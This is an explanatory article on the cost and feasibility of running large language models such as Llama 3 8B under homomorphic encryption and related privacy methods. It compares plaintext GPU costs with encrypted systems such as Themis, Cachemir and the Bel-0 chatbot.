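# The feasibility of running large language models under encryption

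## What a large model costs to run, and what hiding the computation means

A large language model is a program that takes text and continues it. It consists mainly of weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. To produce an answer, the program turns the text into numbers and mostly multiplies them by those weights. Good models need expensive hardware, so most people send their text to a company that has it. That company, or whoever rents it the machines, can read the question, the answer and every value computed in between.

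Some users can't use a hosted model because the provider would see their data. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) gives the example of medical staff who want a model to summarize a patient's history without showing that history to the provider. Running the model at the hospital would keep the history private, but the provider may not want to release the weights.

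There are several ways to run a model on a machine whose owner cannot read the data. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets the machine compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) splits the data into random-looking pieces that go to different parties. An enclave is a sealed part of a processor that keeps its contents from the machine's operator. *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts the overhead of the two cryptographic methods at "orders of magnitude" over plaintext inference, in which everything is readable. Whether that overhead is acceptable depends on how much computation plaintext inference takes, since a thousand times a very small amount may still be manageable.

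### From prompt to answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. It first reads the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill, and then produces the answer one token at a time, a stage called decoding. Each new token depends on all the tokens before it, so the server stores intermediate values for each past token in the KV (key-value) cache to avoid recomputing them at every step.

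These stages strain different parts of the hardware. Garvey (2025), in *Performance of Llama 3.1 8B AI Inference using vLLM on ND-H100-v5*, describes prefill as a multiplication of one matrix by another, limited by the chip's arithmetic speed. Decoding multiplies a single vector by a matrix, which takes little arithmetic but still requires the chip to fetch the entire matrix from memory.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it, with 8 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 16.06 GB, and a chip generating text for one user has to read all of them from memory for every token (Chen, 2026, *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*). NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), has a memory bandwidth of at most 3,350 GB per second. Dividing that bandwidth by the size of the weights, a rule of thumb from *AI Hardware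 Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), gives a ceiling of about 209 tokens per second.

Real systems fall short of that. Chen's measurements on an H100 imply about 16 milliseconds per token, or 62 tokens per second, on fairly plain software. Much of the lost time goes to the CPU, which has to launch a long series of small GPU operations for each token. With its own tuned serving software and a light load, NVIDIA measured 8 milliseconds per token on the same type of card. Reading a prompt is much faster than writing an answer. In the same test, the first output token arrived 23 milliseconds after a 467-token prompt, which is about 0.05 milliseconds per prompt token, compared with 8 per output token.

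### Why sharing the machine makes it cheap

A chip that generates text for one user wastes most of its capacity, because it performs only one or two arithmetic operations for each byte it fetches and could do far more. Operators therefore process many users' requests together in a batch, fetching each block of weights once and applying it to every user's next token before moving on to the following block.

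Serving many users at once greatly increases a machine's output. NVIDIA's *Performance* page for its packaged serving software lists Llama 3.1 8B at 215 tokens per second with one user and 13,348 with 200 users, 62 times as many. The gap between each user's tokens grows from 4.6 to 12.7 milliseconds, a change too small for someone reading the answer on a screen to notice.

The gains from batching are limited, and at 250 users the same system's output falls back to 12,965 tokens per second. One reason for the limit is the KV cache. Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SnowballCost* that concurrent requests share the reading of the weights, but each needs its own cache. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes 128 KB per token of text. One user with 2,048 tokens adds about 0.27 GB, far less than the weights, but a hundred such users add 27 GB, which is more than the weights.

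### The price of a million tokens

Turning speed into money takes one line:

**dollars per million tokens = GPUs × hourly price ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000**

The hourly price is easiest to establish for NVIDIA's H100, which is no longer the company's newest card but has a long public price record. The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* page of SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, shows its rental index falling from $6.62 per hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. The market has tightened since its low point. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, with on-demand capacity sold out. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts an index of actual transactions at $2.74 and the median advertised price at $3.53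 by mid-October. The calculations below use $2.80.

NVIDIA tested the throughput of Llama 3.1 8B on one H100, from a nearly idle card to a saturated one, with prompts of 467 tokens and answers of 256. The dollar figures follow from the formula. The single-user row is derived from the 8 milliseconds per token at light load.

| Load on one H100 | Output tokens per second, all users | Time per token for each user | Dollars per million output tokens |
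|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 125 | 8 ms | 6.22 |
| 2 requests per second | 504 | 8 ms | 1.54 |
| 8 requests per second | 1,959 | 9 ms | 0.40 |
| 32 requests per second | 6,774 | 19 ms | 0.11 |
| As many as the card can take | 9,420 | 39 ms | 0.083 |

The same model on the same card costs $6.22 per million tokens for someone who rents the card alone and about 8 cents in a full batch, a factor of 75. In the last row, however, requests queue and the first token takes 3.3 seconds to appear. At 32 requests per second, the first token takes 50 milliseconds and the price rises only to 11 cents. These prices include reading the prompts, because the card did that work in the same seconds.

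The 8-cent figure depends much more on the length of the text than on the rental price. At the advertised $3.53, it rises only to 10 cents. In a later NVIDIA test with 8-bit weights, one H100 produced 21,109 tokens per second with 128-token prompts and 2,048-token answers, for a cost of 4 cents. With 20,000-token prompts and answers of about the same length, it produced 1,401 tokens per second, for a cost of 56 cents.

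Newer cards are faster, but it's hard to tell whether they are cheaper for a model this small. On MLPerf, an industry benchmark, the cloud company Lambda ran Llama 3.1 8B at 160,403 tokens per second on eight B200 cards, or about 20,050 per card. SemiAnalysis lists the B200 at $3.68 per hour, while EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for late November. Those prices work out to 5 and 13 cents per million tokens. The still newer B300 reaches about 21,400 tokens per second per card in NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub*, which comes to 14 cents at EconoTimes' price of $10.85 per hour. The workloads also differ, so these figures don't show which card is cheapest. They do suggest that running an 8-billion-parameter model in plaintext costs on the order of 10 cents per million tokens, and that the H100's 8 cents is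 a reasonable baseline.

Larger models cost more to run, but as with smaller ones, the price per token rises with the speed each user gets. For Llama 3.3 70B on H100s, SemiAnalysis gives $0.18 per million tokens when each user receives 38 tokens per second, and $0.37 at 78 tokens per second.

### Overhead in time and overhead in cost

This spread makes the phrase "a thousand times slower" almost useless by itself. If an encrypted service needed one second per token on one H100 and could serve only one user at a time, that user would wait 125 times longer than in plaintext, where each token takes 8 milliseconds. But the service would also occupy a card that could otherwise produce 9,420 tokens in that second, so its tokens would cost $778 per million instead of 8 cents, over 9,000 times more. If it needed eight cards to reach one second per token, the wait would still be 125 times longer,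 but the cost would be roughly 75,000 times higher.

Encrypted systems have trouble closing this gap by batching, because each user normally holds a separate key. Lim and colleagues describe FHE systems that pack several inputs into one ciphertext (an encrypted block of data), but this works only if several users share a key, which gives up much of the privacy encryption is meant to provide, or if one user submits many queries at once. A hospital could batch ten thousand records to summarize overnight, but a person chatting with an assistant sends only one query at a time.

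Packing can also make the cost per input low even when latency is high. Zeng and colleagues report that CryptoNets, an early FHE system that recognized handwritten digits, took 250 seconds to run its model on a batch of 4,096 images, or about 0.06 seconds of machine time per image. Anyone who wanted a single digit would still have waited the full 250 seconds, because an operation on a ciphertext takes just as long when most of its slots are empty. Researchers call the smaller number "amortized latency", which is confusing because it measures cost rather than how long anyone waits.

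The current results for BERT-Base, a small and old language model, also mix single-input times with batch averages. Lim and colleagues list 100.55 seconds for one input with their own system, Tricycle, which is how long a user waits. They also list amortized figures of 284 seconds for MOAI and 225 seconds for ARION, which runs on ordinary processors rather than GPUs. Those two figures are averaged over a batch, and users wait longer than these averages.

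MPC servers spend much of their time waiting for messages from each other. A waiting processor can in principle run other jobs, so a long delay may not mean an equally high bill, though the network traffic also costs money.

"Overhead factor" without a qualifier means the protected run's cost per token divided by the cost per token of the same model in a full plaintext batch. "Overhead in time" means the protected run's seconds per token divided by the seconds per token that a single user gets in plaintext. For an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, the plaintext figures are 8 cents per million tokens and 8 milliseconds per token. Later figures in GPU-hours per token are treated as costs.

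### What can be hidden, and from whom

"Private" can mean different things, depending on what is hidden and from whom. The user wants to hide the prompt and the answer, and the model's developer wants to hide the weights. Somebody might also want to hide the program itself, because the operations and their order would reveal the model's design. Any of this might need to be hidden from the machine's owner, from the other servers if several take part, or from an outside checker who wants evidence that the provider ran the model it advertised.

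| Method | Who cannot read the prompt and answer | Who cannot read the weights | Can the program stay hidden? | Whom or what the user trusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext on a provider's machine | Outsiders only | The user | Not from the machine's owner | The provider and the machine's owner |
| Plaintext on the user's own machine | Everyone but the user | Everyone but the user, if the model is secret at all | Not from the user | Their own machine |
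| FHE | The machine's owner | The user; the owner too, if the weights are also encrypted | Not without encoding the program as encrypted data | The encryption scheme |
| MPC | Each server on its own | Each server on its own, if the developer splits the weights as well | No | The servers not to pool their pieces |
| Enclave | The machine's owner | The machine's owner and the user | Yes, but then the user cannot check what it does | The chip's maker and its hardware |
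| Zero-knowledge proof | An outside checker, if the prover wishes | An outside checker | No | The machine's owner, for privacy |

FHE requires the least trust in other people. The user encrypts the prompt and keeps the key, the server computes on the ciphertext, and only the user can decrypt the result. Lim and colleagues describe this as privacy without any trust in the server. The user must still trust that a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is too hard for an attacker to solve. The server can usually read the model's weights, which is fine when the model provider owns the machine. If the provider rents the machine, hiding the weights from its owner means multiplying one ciphertext by another at every layer. Lim and colleagues count that among the most computationally intensive operations in CKKS, the FHE scheme that most of these systems use.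 Encryption alone also doesn't guarantee that the server ran the right model or returned a meaningful result.

MPC's security depends on an assumption about how the parties behave instead of on a hard mathematical problem. The simplest scheme splits a number into two random-looking shares that add up to it. To share the number 5 modulo 16, one party might receive 11 and the other 10, since 21 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 16. Neither party can learn anything about the 5 from its own share. The parties can add shared numbers without communicating, but multiplications and comparisons need extra steps and many messages. Zeng and colleagues cite a system called CrypTFlow2 that exchanged 371 GB and took an hour over a long-distance network to run ResNet-50, an image classifier far smaller than any modern language model. Users have to trust the parties not to combine their shares. Most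 of the research also assumes that every party follows the protocol and only tries to learn what it can from the data it handles. Some protocols remain secure even when parties break the rules, but they are usually slower.

An enclave runs the model as ordinary arithmetic inside a protected region of the chip. The hardware signs a statement of which software it has loaded, which the user can check remotely. The operator can still batch many users' requests together, which is hard with the cryptographic methods. Lim and colleagues call the approach practical and name three companies that have adopted it (Duality Technologies, NEAR.AI and Tinfoil), but they also note that it relies on a strong trust assumption. The user has to trust that the manufacturer built the chip properly and guards its signing keys, and that nobody with physical access to the machine has found a way into the enclave.

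Zero-knowledge proofs are often discussed alongside encrypted inference, but they solve a different problem. They let a provider convince a checker that a given answer came from a given model without showing the checker the weights. Making such a proof is slow. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, took just under 15 minutes to prove one inference run of a 13-billion-parameter model. This comparison leaves these proofs out because the machine that runs the model and produces the proof processes the prompt unencrypted, so the hospital's records would be as exposed as before.

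## Llama 3 8B on an encrypted prompt, step by step

In September 2026, four researchers at Shandong University presented Themis, an open-source program that runs Llama 3 8B on an encrypted prompt. On one H100, it takes 366.4 seconds to read 128 tokens, compared with a few milliseconds in plaintext. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) breaks this time down by step. An earlier program, Cerium, is also open source and runs the prefill of the same model on several GPUs (*A Scalable Multi-GPU Framework for Encrypted Large-Model Inference*, 2025), although the Themis researchers believe theirs is the first open-source program of its kind.

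Themis uses CKKS, which can only add encrypted numbers, multiply them and shift their positions. Themis has to rebuild everything in the model from these three operations, and it can do only a limited number of multiplications in a row. The first working form of homomorphic encryption also had this limit.

### Noise and bootstrapping

Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos suggested in 1978 that a machine might compute on data it cannot read, but they found no secure way to do it. Craig Gentry found one in 2009. *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (Gentry, 2010) explains the idea with a simplified scheme that uses only whole numbers.

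The secret key is an odd number, say 101 (a real key would have thousands of bits). To encrypt a bit, the user picks a small number that is even for 0 and odd for 1, then adds a random multiple of 101. A 1 might become 3 + 7 × 101 = 710 or 5 + 4 × 101 = 409. To decrypt, the user finds the distance to the nearest multiple of 101 and checks whether it is odd. The small numbers 3 and 5 are the noise. Without them, anyone could recover the key as the greatest common divisor of a few ciphertexts.

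Anyone can multiply the two ciphertexts without the key. The product, 290,390, is 15 above a multiple of 101. Because 15 is odd, the product decrypts to 1, which is correct. But the noise has grown to 15, and another multiplication by 409 raises it to 75. The nearest multiple of 101 is now the next one up, 26 away. Because 26 is even, the result decrypts to 0, which is wrong.

Gentry's solution, bootstrapping, has the server decrypt the value without seeing it. The user gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the server uses that copy to run the decryption procedure as another computation on encrypted data. The output is a new encryption of the same value, with only the noise that the procedure added.

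Gentry compares this to assembling jewellery in a locked glovebox whose gloves stiffen after a minute. The worker puts the box inside a second one that already contains the first box's key, unlocks it and carries on with the second box's gloves. Unlocking, which represents decryption, must take less than a minute, and Gentry had to modify the scheme to make decryption simple enough. The method also involves giving away an encrypted copy of the key. No known attack exploits this in most schemes, but its safety is usually hard to prove.

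### What a CKKS ciphertext contains

The toy scheme encrypts one bit at a time, which would be impractical for a language model. CKKS encrypts a long list of numbers at once. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains CKKS clearly, and its usual parameters are close to those of Themis.

The user finds a polynomial with 65,536 coefficients whose values at certain fixed points are the 32,768 numbers to be encrypted. The user then multiplies the coefficients by a large scaling factor and rounds them to whole numbers. Adding or multiplying two polynomials adds or multiplies their values at every point, so one operation acts on all 32,768 numbers, each in its own "slot".

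To encrypt the polynomial m, the user needs a secret polynomial s, whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1. The user draws a random polynomial a and some small noise e, and computes

**b = −a × s + m + e**

with every coefficient taken modulo a very large number Q. The ciphertext is the pair (a, b). Anyone who knows s can compute a × s + b and get m + e. The noise stays in the result, but it only disturbs the last digits, much like a rounding error. Recovering m without s would mean solving a lattice problem called Ring-LWE (ring learning with errors).

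To add two ciphertexts, the server adds their halves. To multiply a ciphertext by a readable polynomial, it multiplies both halves. Multiplying two ciphertexts is harder because the result contains s × s. The server has to use a helper key supplied by the user to convert the result back to a form that s alone can decrypt. Rotation, which shifts all the numbers by some number of slots, needs the same kind of conversion. Lim and colleagues rank ciphertext multiplication and rotation as the most computationally intensive operations after bootstrapping.

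Each multiplication also uses up part of Q. The product of two scaled numbers contains the scaling factor twice, so the server divides by it once, which shrinks Q by the same factor. Researchers measure what is left of Q in levels. Themis has a chain of 37 levels, with a first modulus of 60 bits and later ones of 59 bits each. When the levels run out, the server has to bootstrap.

In CKKS, bootstrapping restores the modulus but slightly increases the noise. It also uses up a good part of the levels it restores, so the model can do far fewer than 37 multiplications between bootstraps.

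These parameters fix the size of a ciphertext. A fresh one has two polynomials with 65,536 coefficients each, and each coefficient has 60 + 37 × 59 = 2,243 bits, which fit into 38 computer words of 8 bytes:

**2 × 65,536 × 38 × 8 bytes ≈ 40 MB**

A 40 MB ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers, which would take up 66 KB unencrypted at 16 bits each, so encryption makes them about 600 times larger. The ciphertext shrinks as it loses levels, but it still takes up about 1 MB at the lowest level, or 16 times the plaintext size. Llama 3 8B represents each token by 4,096 numbers, so a 128-token prompt fills 16 ciphertexts, which take up to 640 MB instead of 1 MB. In the widest part of each layer, where every token has 14,336 numbers, the same prompt fills 56 ciphertexts.

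A longer modulus allows more multiplications, but it also makes the encryption easier to break. Using a standard tool for estimating lattice attacks, Kim finds that a ring of 65,536 coefficients gives 128-bit security only up to a modulus of 1,750 bits. At 128-bit security, an attack takes about 2^128 steps. Themis uses a longer modulus, and extrapolating from Kim's figures gives rough estimates of 100 bits of security for its ciphertexts and nearer 80 for its helper keys, which need an even longer modulus. By contrast, Park and colleagues choose their parameters to reach 128 bits. Themis could reach 128 bits with a shorter chain and more frequent bootstrapping, or with a ring twice as large, but either change would probably push the time above 366 seconds.

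A quantum algorithm that Anthropic published in November 2026 raises a small doubt about the choice of ring. It attacks some problems of the Ring-LWE family, and its advantage over older attacks grows with the size of the ring. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the US encryption standards. Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that these standards use ring sizes of 256 to 1,024, far too small for the algorithm to help. CKKS uses the same type of ring at size 65,536. CIRG did not assess homomorphic encryption, so it's unclear whether that is large enough for the algorithm to help. The attack would also need a large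 quantum computer.

### Multiplying by the weights

The user's computer splits the prompt into tokens, looks up each token's embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers, then encrypts the embeddings and sends them to the server. The server keeps the model's weights unencrypted and runs the ciphertexts through its 32 layers, which all have the same structure.

Most of the work in a layer is multiplying the tokens' numbers by matrices of weights. CKKS has no matrix multiplication of its own, and Shokri and Tsoutsos (2026), in *Terrazzo*, say that encrypted matrix products dominate the cost of running such models. The usual trick is to cut the matrix into diagonals. Take the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the encrypted list (5, 6):

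- The main diagonal (1, 4) times (5, 6) gives (5, 24).
- The other diagonal (2, 3) times the rotated list (6, 5) gives (12, 15).
- Their sum is (17, 39), which is the correct product.

A matrix with 4,096 columns has 4,096 such diagonals, and the server must encode each one as a polynomial before multiplying a ciphertext by it. This encoding was the main bottleneck when Fan and colleagues adapted an earlier system, THOR, to Llama. THOR's designers built it for BERT-Base, which it runs in 602 seconds according to Lim and colleagues, and assumed the weights would be encoded in advance. With Llama's wider matrices, THOR's layout needs 425,984 encoded polynomials per layer. Storing them would take over 220 GB per layer even at the lowest level, where each polynomial takes half a megabyte, so the server has to produce them during the run. In one profile, this took 28 of the 44 seconds spent on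 a layer's matrix products.

Themis arranges the numbers so that one encoded diagonal works for many ciphertexts. Compared with a layout without reuse, it encodes the weights a sixteenth as often for some matrices and an eighth as often for the others. Encoding time in the first layer fell from 30.33 seconds to 1.07, and the total time for multiplying by weights fell from 41.37 seconds to 5.32.

Park and colleagues store numbers directly in the coefficients for these steps, which may be faster because it reduces an encrypted matrix product to a few ordinary ones, which standard software computes very quickly. The server then has to convert between the two formats, and the library Themis is built on doesn't fully support that yet.

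### Attention and the other functions

In attention, the model compares tokens with each other. It computes a query, a key and a value from each token's numbers. The product of one token's query with another's key gives a score for how relevant the second token is to the first. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the model uses these weights to average the values.

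All of these numbers come from the prompt, so the server has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts. In the first layer, Themis computes the scores in 0.34 seconds and averages the values in 0.46 seconds, compared with 9.88 and 2.38 seconds for the THOR-style version. Much of the THOR-style version's time goes into rotations that rearrange the slots. Themis computes the scores in the arrangement that softmax needs, and softmax leaves its output in the arrangement that the averaging needs.

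Softmax requires exponentials and a division, neither of which CKKS can do. RMSNorm, which rescales each token's numbers to a standard size, needs an inverse square root. SiLU, which the model applies in the wide part of the layer, also contains an exponential. Some researchers replace such functions with simpler ones and retrain the model. Themis keeps the original model and approximates each function with a polynomial, because polynomials need only additions and multiplications.

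Softmax is the most awkward of the three because its inputs can be far apart. Themis uses a method by Cho and colleagues that starts with smaller inputs and works up. The server halves the scores k times, applies a polynomial for the exponential, and then doubles the scores back k times with the identity

**softmax(2x)ᵢ = softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σⱼ softmax(x)ⱼ²**

For example, softmax of the scores 0 and −1 is (0.731, 0.269). Squaring both and dividing by the sum of the squares gives (0.881, 0.119), which is the softmax of 0 and −2.

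Each doubling needs one normalization value per row of scores, and these values take up only a few slots. Themis gathers them into one ciphertext and bootstraps only that, not the much larger set of scores. Most layers need two doublings, but the first two layers need four and the last needs five because their scores are more spread out. Programs normally also subtract each row's largest score before starting, to keep the exponentials small. The server can't see which score is largest, so it subtracts a limit the developers measured beforehand.

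The table shows where the time goes in a middle layer.

| Step in layer 16 | Themis, seconds | THOR-style version, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Computing queries, keys and values | 1.09 | 5.71 |
| Attention, including softmax | 1.40 | 11.70 |
| Output matrix of the attention step | 0.24 | 5.42 |
| Wide part of the layer, including SiLU | 4.32 | 27.24 |
| Rearranging slots | 1.27 | 0.92 |
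| Bootstrapping | 2.30 | 5.10 |
| Other | 0.01 | 4.56 |
| Whole layer | 11.12 | 60.87 |

Bootstrapping takes only about a fifth of the time here, although researchers often describe it as the slowest part of FHE. The wide part of the layer, which has most of the weights, takes nearly twice as long as bootstrapping.

### Why a few large values are expensive

A polynomial only imitates a function within a limited range. Outside that range it can shoot off towards enormous values. The developers therefore need to know how large the inputs can get, and a wider range requires a polynomial of higher degree. Fan and colleagues use a standard bound from approximation theory. If h is half the width of the range, a polynomial of degree d can reach an error of at most

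**C × (h / d)^s**

where s describes how smooth the function is and C is a constant that depends on the function. To keep the error below a tolerance τ, it is therefore enough to choose

**d ≥ h × (C / τ)^(1/s)**

By this bound, doubling the range doubles the required degree. The bound is conservative, and very smooth functions need a lower degree, but the degree still rises with the range. Evaluating a polynomial of degree d takes about log₂(d + 1) levels and on the order of √d ciphertext multiplications. By the same bound, a range 300 times wider would take about eight more levels and 17 times as many multiplications.

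Language models do produce ranges like that. Park and colleagues, who worked mainly with the older Llama 2 7B, found inputs to RMSNorm as large as 2,244. Only a few values are nearly that large. A plaintext program could handle them separately, but under encryption the server can't detect which slots hold them, and it applies the same polynomial to every slot of a ciphertext anyway. A few outliers therefore increase the computation needed for all the other values.

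Large values also hurt bootstrapping, which works properly only on values between −1 and 1. The server has to scale larger numbers down before bootstrapping and back up after it, which also scales up the error. With a limit of 2,244, this loses 11 bits of precision, while Park and colleagues aim for 12 bits in total.

The developers reduce the outliers in two ways, both borrowed from research on ordinary models. The largest values appear when the model first processes certain special tokens, so the developers can put those tokens in front of every prompt and compute their KV cache entries once, in plaintext. This reveals nothing about the user because the tokens are the same for everyone. It alone cuts the largest RMSNorm input from 2,244 to 7.65 and the largest SiLU input from 23 to 10.8. The largest softmax input falls less, from 39 to 33.

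Other outliers appear in the same few of the 4,096 positions, whatever the token. Rotating the whole list in 4,096-dimensional space spreads them out. (This is a geometric rotation, not a shift of slots.) A rotation preserves the list's length as a vector, so a list with a single 64 and zeros everywhere else can become 4,096 values of size 1. The developers build the reverse rotation into the next weight matrix, so the model's output stays the same and the server does no extra work. In one set of matrices, the largest output was 311. The added tokens alone reduced it to 12, the rotation alone to 15, and both together to 1.9.

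Themis adopts this preparation, then sets each range by measuring the extremes on sample text and adding 20%. Typical large values were about the same in two collections of general text, WikiText-2 and C4, but Fan and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee that every prompt stays in range. An unusual prompt could push a value outside its range, and the server couldn't detect it.

The required degree also depends on the error the model can tolerate. Fan and colleagues started from a uniform error limit of 2^−12, or about 0.00024. They added random errors to the plaintext model and found that it could tolerate far larger ones, up to 0.02 for SiLU. Loosening the limit cut the average degree of the SiLU polynomials from 64 to 23. But the time for the whole wide part of the layer only fell from 4.30 to 3.98 seconds, so most of Themis' speed comes from how it packs the numbers.

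### The complete run

In the full test, Themis ran a 128-token prompt through all 32 layers on one H100 with 80 GB of memory. The run took 366.4 seconds and used at most 58.9 GiB of GPU memory. The THOR-style version took 1,651.9 seconds on the same card with the same encryption parameters, so Themis was 4.5 times faster.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because Fan and colleagues wrote the slower version themselves, adapting a layout for BERT-Base to a much larger model. Its timings are also somewhat inconsistent, since 32 layers at 60.87 seconds each would take 1,948 seconds, well above the measured total. Themis's layers total about 356 seconds, and the extra softmax rounds in a few layers can plausibly explain the remaining ten seconds.

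Themis takes 2.9 seconds to process each prompt token. In the NVIDIA test of Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size, an H100 took about 0.05 milliseconds per token in plaintext, so processing the prompt takes roughly 58,000 times longer under encryption. At $2.80 per hour, the Themis run costs 28 cents, or about $2,200 per million prompt tokens. Processing a million prompt tokens in plaintext costs about 4 cents at the same hourly rate.

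The polynomials seem to reduce the model's quality only slightly. Fan and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. It rose from 12.67 to 12.79 when they replaced the functions with polynomials. They ran this test in plaintext, on only eight passages of 128 tokens. For the encrypted run, the paper's table still has "XXX" where the perplexity should be. The only direct evidence of quality under encryption is one prompt that they ran three times, getting the expected next token each time.

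Park and colleagues simulated the errors of CKKS in plaintext and found that Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 6.13 at 12 bits of precision, the same as without encryption, and 6.33 at 9 bits. These figures come from a different test and aren't comparable with the 12.67. They are some indirect evidence that encryption wouldn't make the model much worse, but nobody has shown that for Themis.

### What the figure leaves out

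The 366.4 seconds cover only the server's work on the 32 layers. The client also splits the prompt into tokens, looks up their numbers in the model's lookup table and encrypts them. This takes little computing power, but the client has to store the table and upload the ciphertexts, which may run to hundreds of megabytes. It also has to send the server helper keys for multiplication and rotation. Each key is over 200 MB with Themis' settings, although the client can reuse the keys for later prompts.

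The run also ends with the output of the last layer, which is enough to determine only one token. The measured time excludes turning this output into a score for every possible token and choosing a token from those scores. Each further token would need another pass through all 32 layers, with an encrypted KV cache to carry over the earlier results.

Themis hides the prompt and everything the server computes from it, but not the number of tokens in the prompt. The server can also read the weights, which doesn't matter for Llama 3, whose weights are public, but would for a secret model on rented machines.

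Fan and colleagues also don't consider servers that cheat. A server could save money by running a smaller model, or tamper with the weights to slant the answers. Doing so wouldn't by itself let it read the prompt, but the answer would decrypt normally and the user would have no sign that anything was wrong.

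## Generating answers under encryption: Bel-0 and the prototypes before it

Themis stops after processing the prompt. To generate an answer, the server also has to choose each token and feed it back into the model for another full pass. Most encrypted systems before 2026 didn't generate answers. They ran models like BERT, which classify text, or stopped after processing the prompt.

On November 30, 2026, the Belgian company Belfort put an encrypted chatbot called Bel-0 online. It runs Llama 3.1 8B and generates 1.7 tokens per second, which is slow for a chatbot but far faster than most researchers had managed a year earlier.

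### A cache that grows under encryption

Decoding under encryption is very slow without a KV cache. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) estimate that a CPU would take 23,332 seconds per new token to run one layer of Llama 3 8B with the methods of MOAI, and 32,088 seconds with those of THOR, neither of which has a cache. Adding a simple cache reduces the time to 823 seconds.

The hard part is arranging the cache. Moving an encrypted number to another slot takes a rotation, so programmers decide in advance where every number goes. THOR and MOAI assume a fixed number of tokens, but during decoding the cache grows at every step.

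Cachemir leaves slots empty for future tokens. A ciphertext has 32,768 slots and each token's key has 4,096 numbers, so the keys of eight tokens fit into one ciphertext. Cachemir stores the first number of all eight keys side by side, then the second number of all eight, and so on. For example, a cache with room for two keys of two numbers each might hold (3, 0, 5, 0) after the first token. The server computes the next token's key in the form (0, 7, 0, 2) and adds it, which gives (3, 7, 5, 2). The values that attention averages need a different layout, spread over many ciphertexts, but the server adds new values in much the same way.

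A single token also fills only an eighth of a ciphertext when the server multiplies it by the weights. Cachemir fills the other slots with seven more copies of the token and multiplies all eight at once, each by a different diagonal of the weight matrix. A matrix with 4,096 diagonals therefore takes 512 multiplications instead of 4,096.

The encrypted cache takes up about 17 GB for 1,024 tokens, compared with 0.13 GB in plaintext. Bootstrapping also takes a larger share of the runtime than it did in prefill. On a GPU, it accounts for 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds that Cachemir takes per layer, or 59%, compared with about a fifth in Themis. During prefill, eight tokens share each ciphertext and therefore each bootstrap, but during decoding every token needs its own.

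### Choosing a token without decrypting it

After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which has 128,256 entries in Llama 3. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program usually draws one token at random using those probabilities.

An encrypted system could send the scores to the user, whose computer would decrypt them, pick a token, encrypt it and send it back. The prompt would stay private, but the user's computer would have to do this for every token. The user would also see all the scores, which a developer with a secret model may not want.

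*Hyperion* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets the server draw the token instead. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their running totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. The server draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.6, and takes the first token whose running total exceeds it, which is the second.

Comparisons take a lot of computation in CKKS because the server must approximate a jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth polynomial. But the running totals are in the slots of one ciphertext, so the server can compare them all with 0.6 at once, which gives (0, 1, 1). Subtracting each entry's left neighbour leaves (0, 1, 0), an encrypted marker for the second token. The server can multiply this marker by the table of embeddings to get the input for the next pass, without learning which token it chose.

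Hyperion takes 0.14 seconds on a GPU to choose a token from a vocabulary of 32,000, which is about 100 times faster than earlier methods. At the same rate, Llama 3's larger vocabulary would take about 0.56 seconds. That is a small addition for a system that needs a minute or more per token, but Bel-0 takes only 0.59 seconds for the whole step, so Belfort must either split this work among its GPUs or choose tokens another way.

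The server also can't see the marker that ends an answer. Either the user's computer tells it when to stop, which reveals the answer's length, or the server has to generate text up to a fixed limit every time.

### The prototypes

The early tests were small. *EncryptedLLM*, from 2025, timed a single pass through GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, and found a GPU over 200 times faster than a CPU. For Llama 3 8B, Park and colleagues cite a MOAI run that took 225 seconds to process a prompt of 8 tokens on one A100, an older data-centre GPU. Jayashankar and colleagues then used Cerium, their multi-GPU program, to read 128 tokens in 295 seconds on eight H100s or 134 seconds on eight B200s. Themis later needed more time, 366 seconds, but only one H100, so it used less than a sixth of the GPU time of Cerium's H100 run. (Its encryption settings are probably weaker than the usual 128 bits, which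 helps.)

Cachemir was among the first systems to address decoding for a model of this size. Yu and colleagues report under 100 seconds per token on one A100, with encryption settings that meet the 128-bit standard. They timed the parts of one layer rather than a complete run. The parts add up to 3.02 seconds, so 32 layers come to 97 seconds, leaving out the time to score the vocabulary and choose a token. They also say that the encoded weights take up hundreds of gigabytes. Their card has 80 GB, so a real run would have to load or encode weights as it went along.

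The 97 seconds per output token include about 12 seconds for reading the prompt, because Yu and colleagues spread that reading time over the roughly 450 tokens that follow. Reading a prompt of just 64 tokens would therefore take around an hour and a half. Cachemir suits long answers to short questions, but even those would take most of a day.

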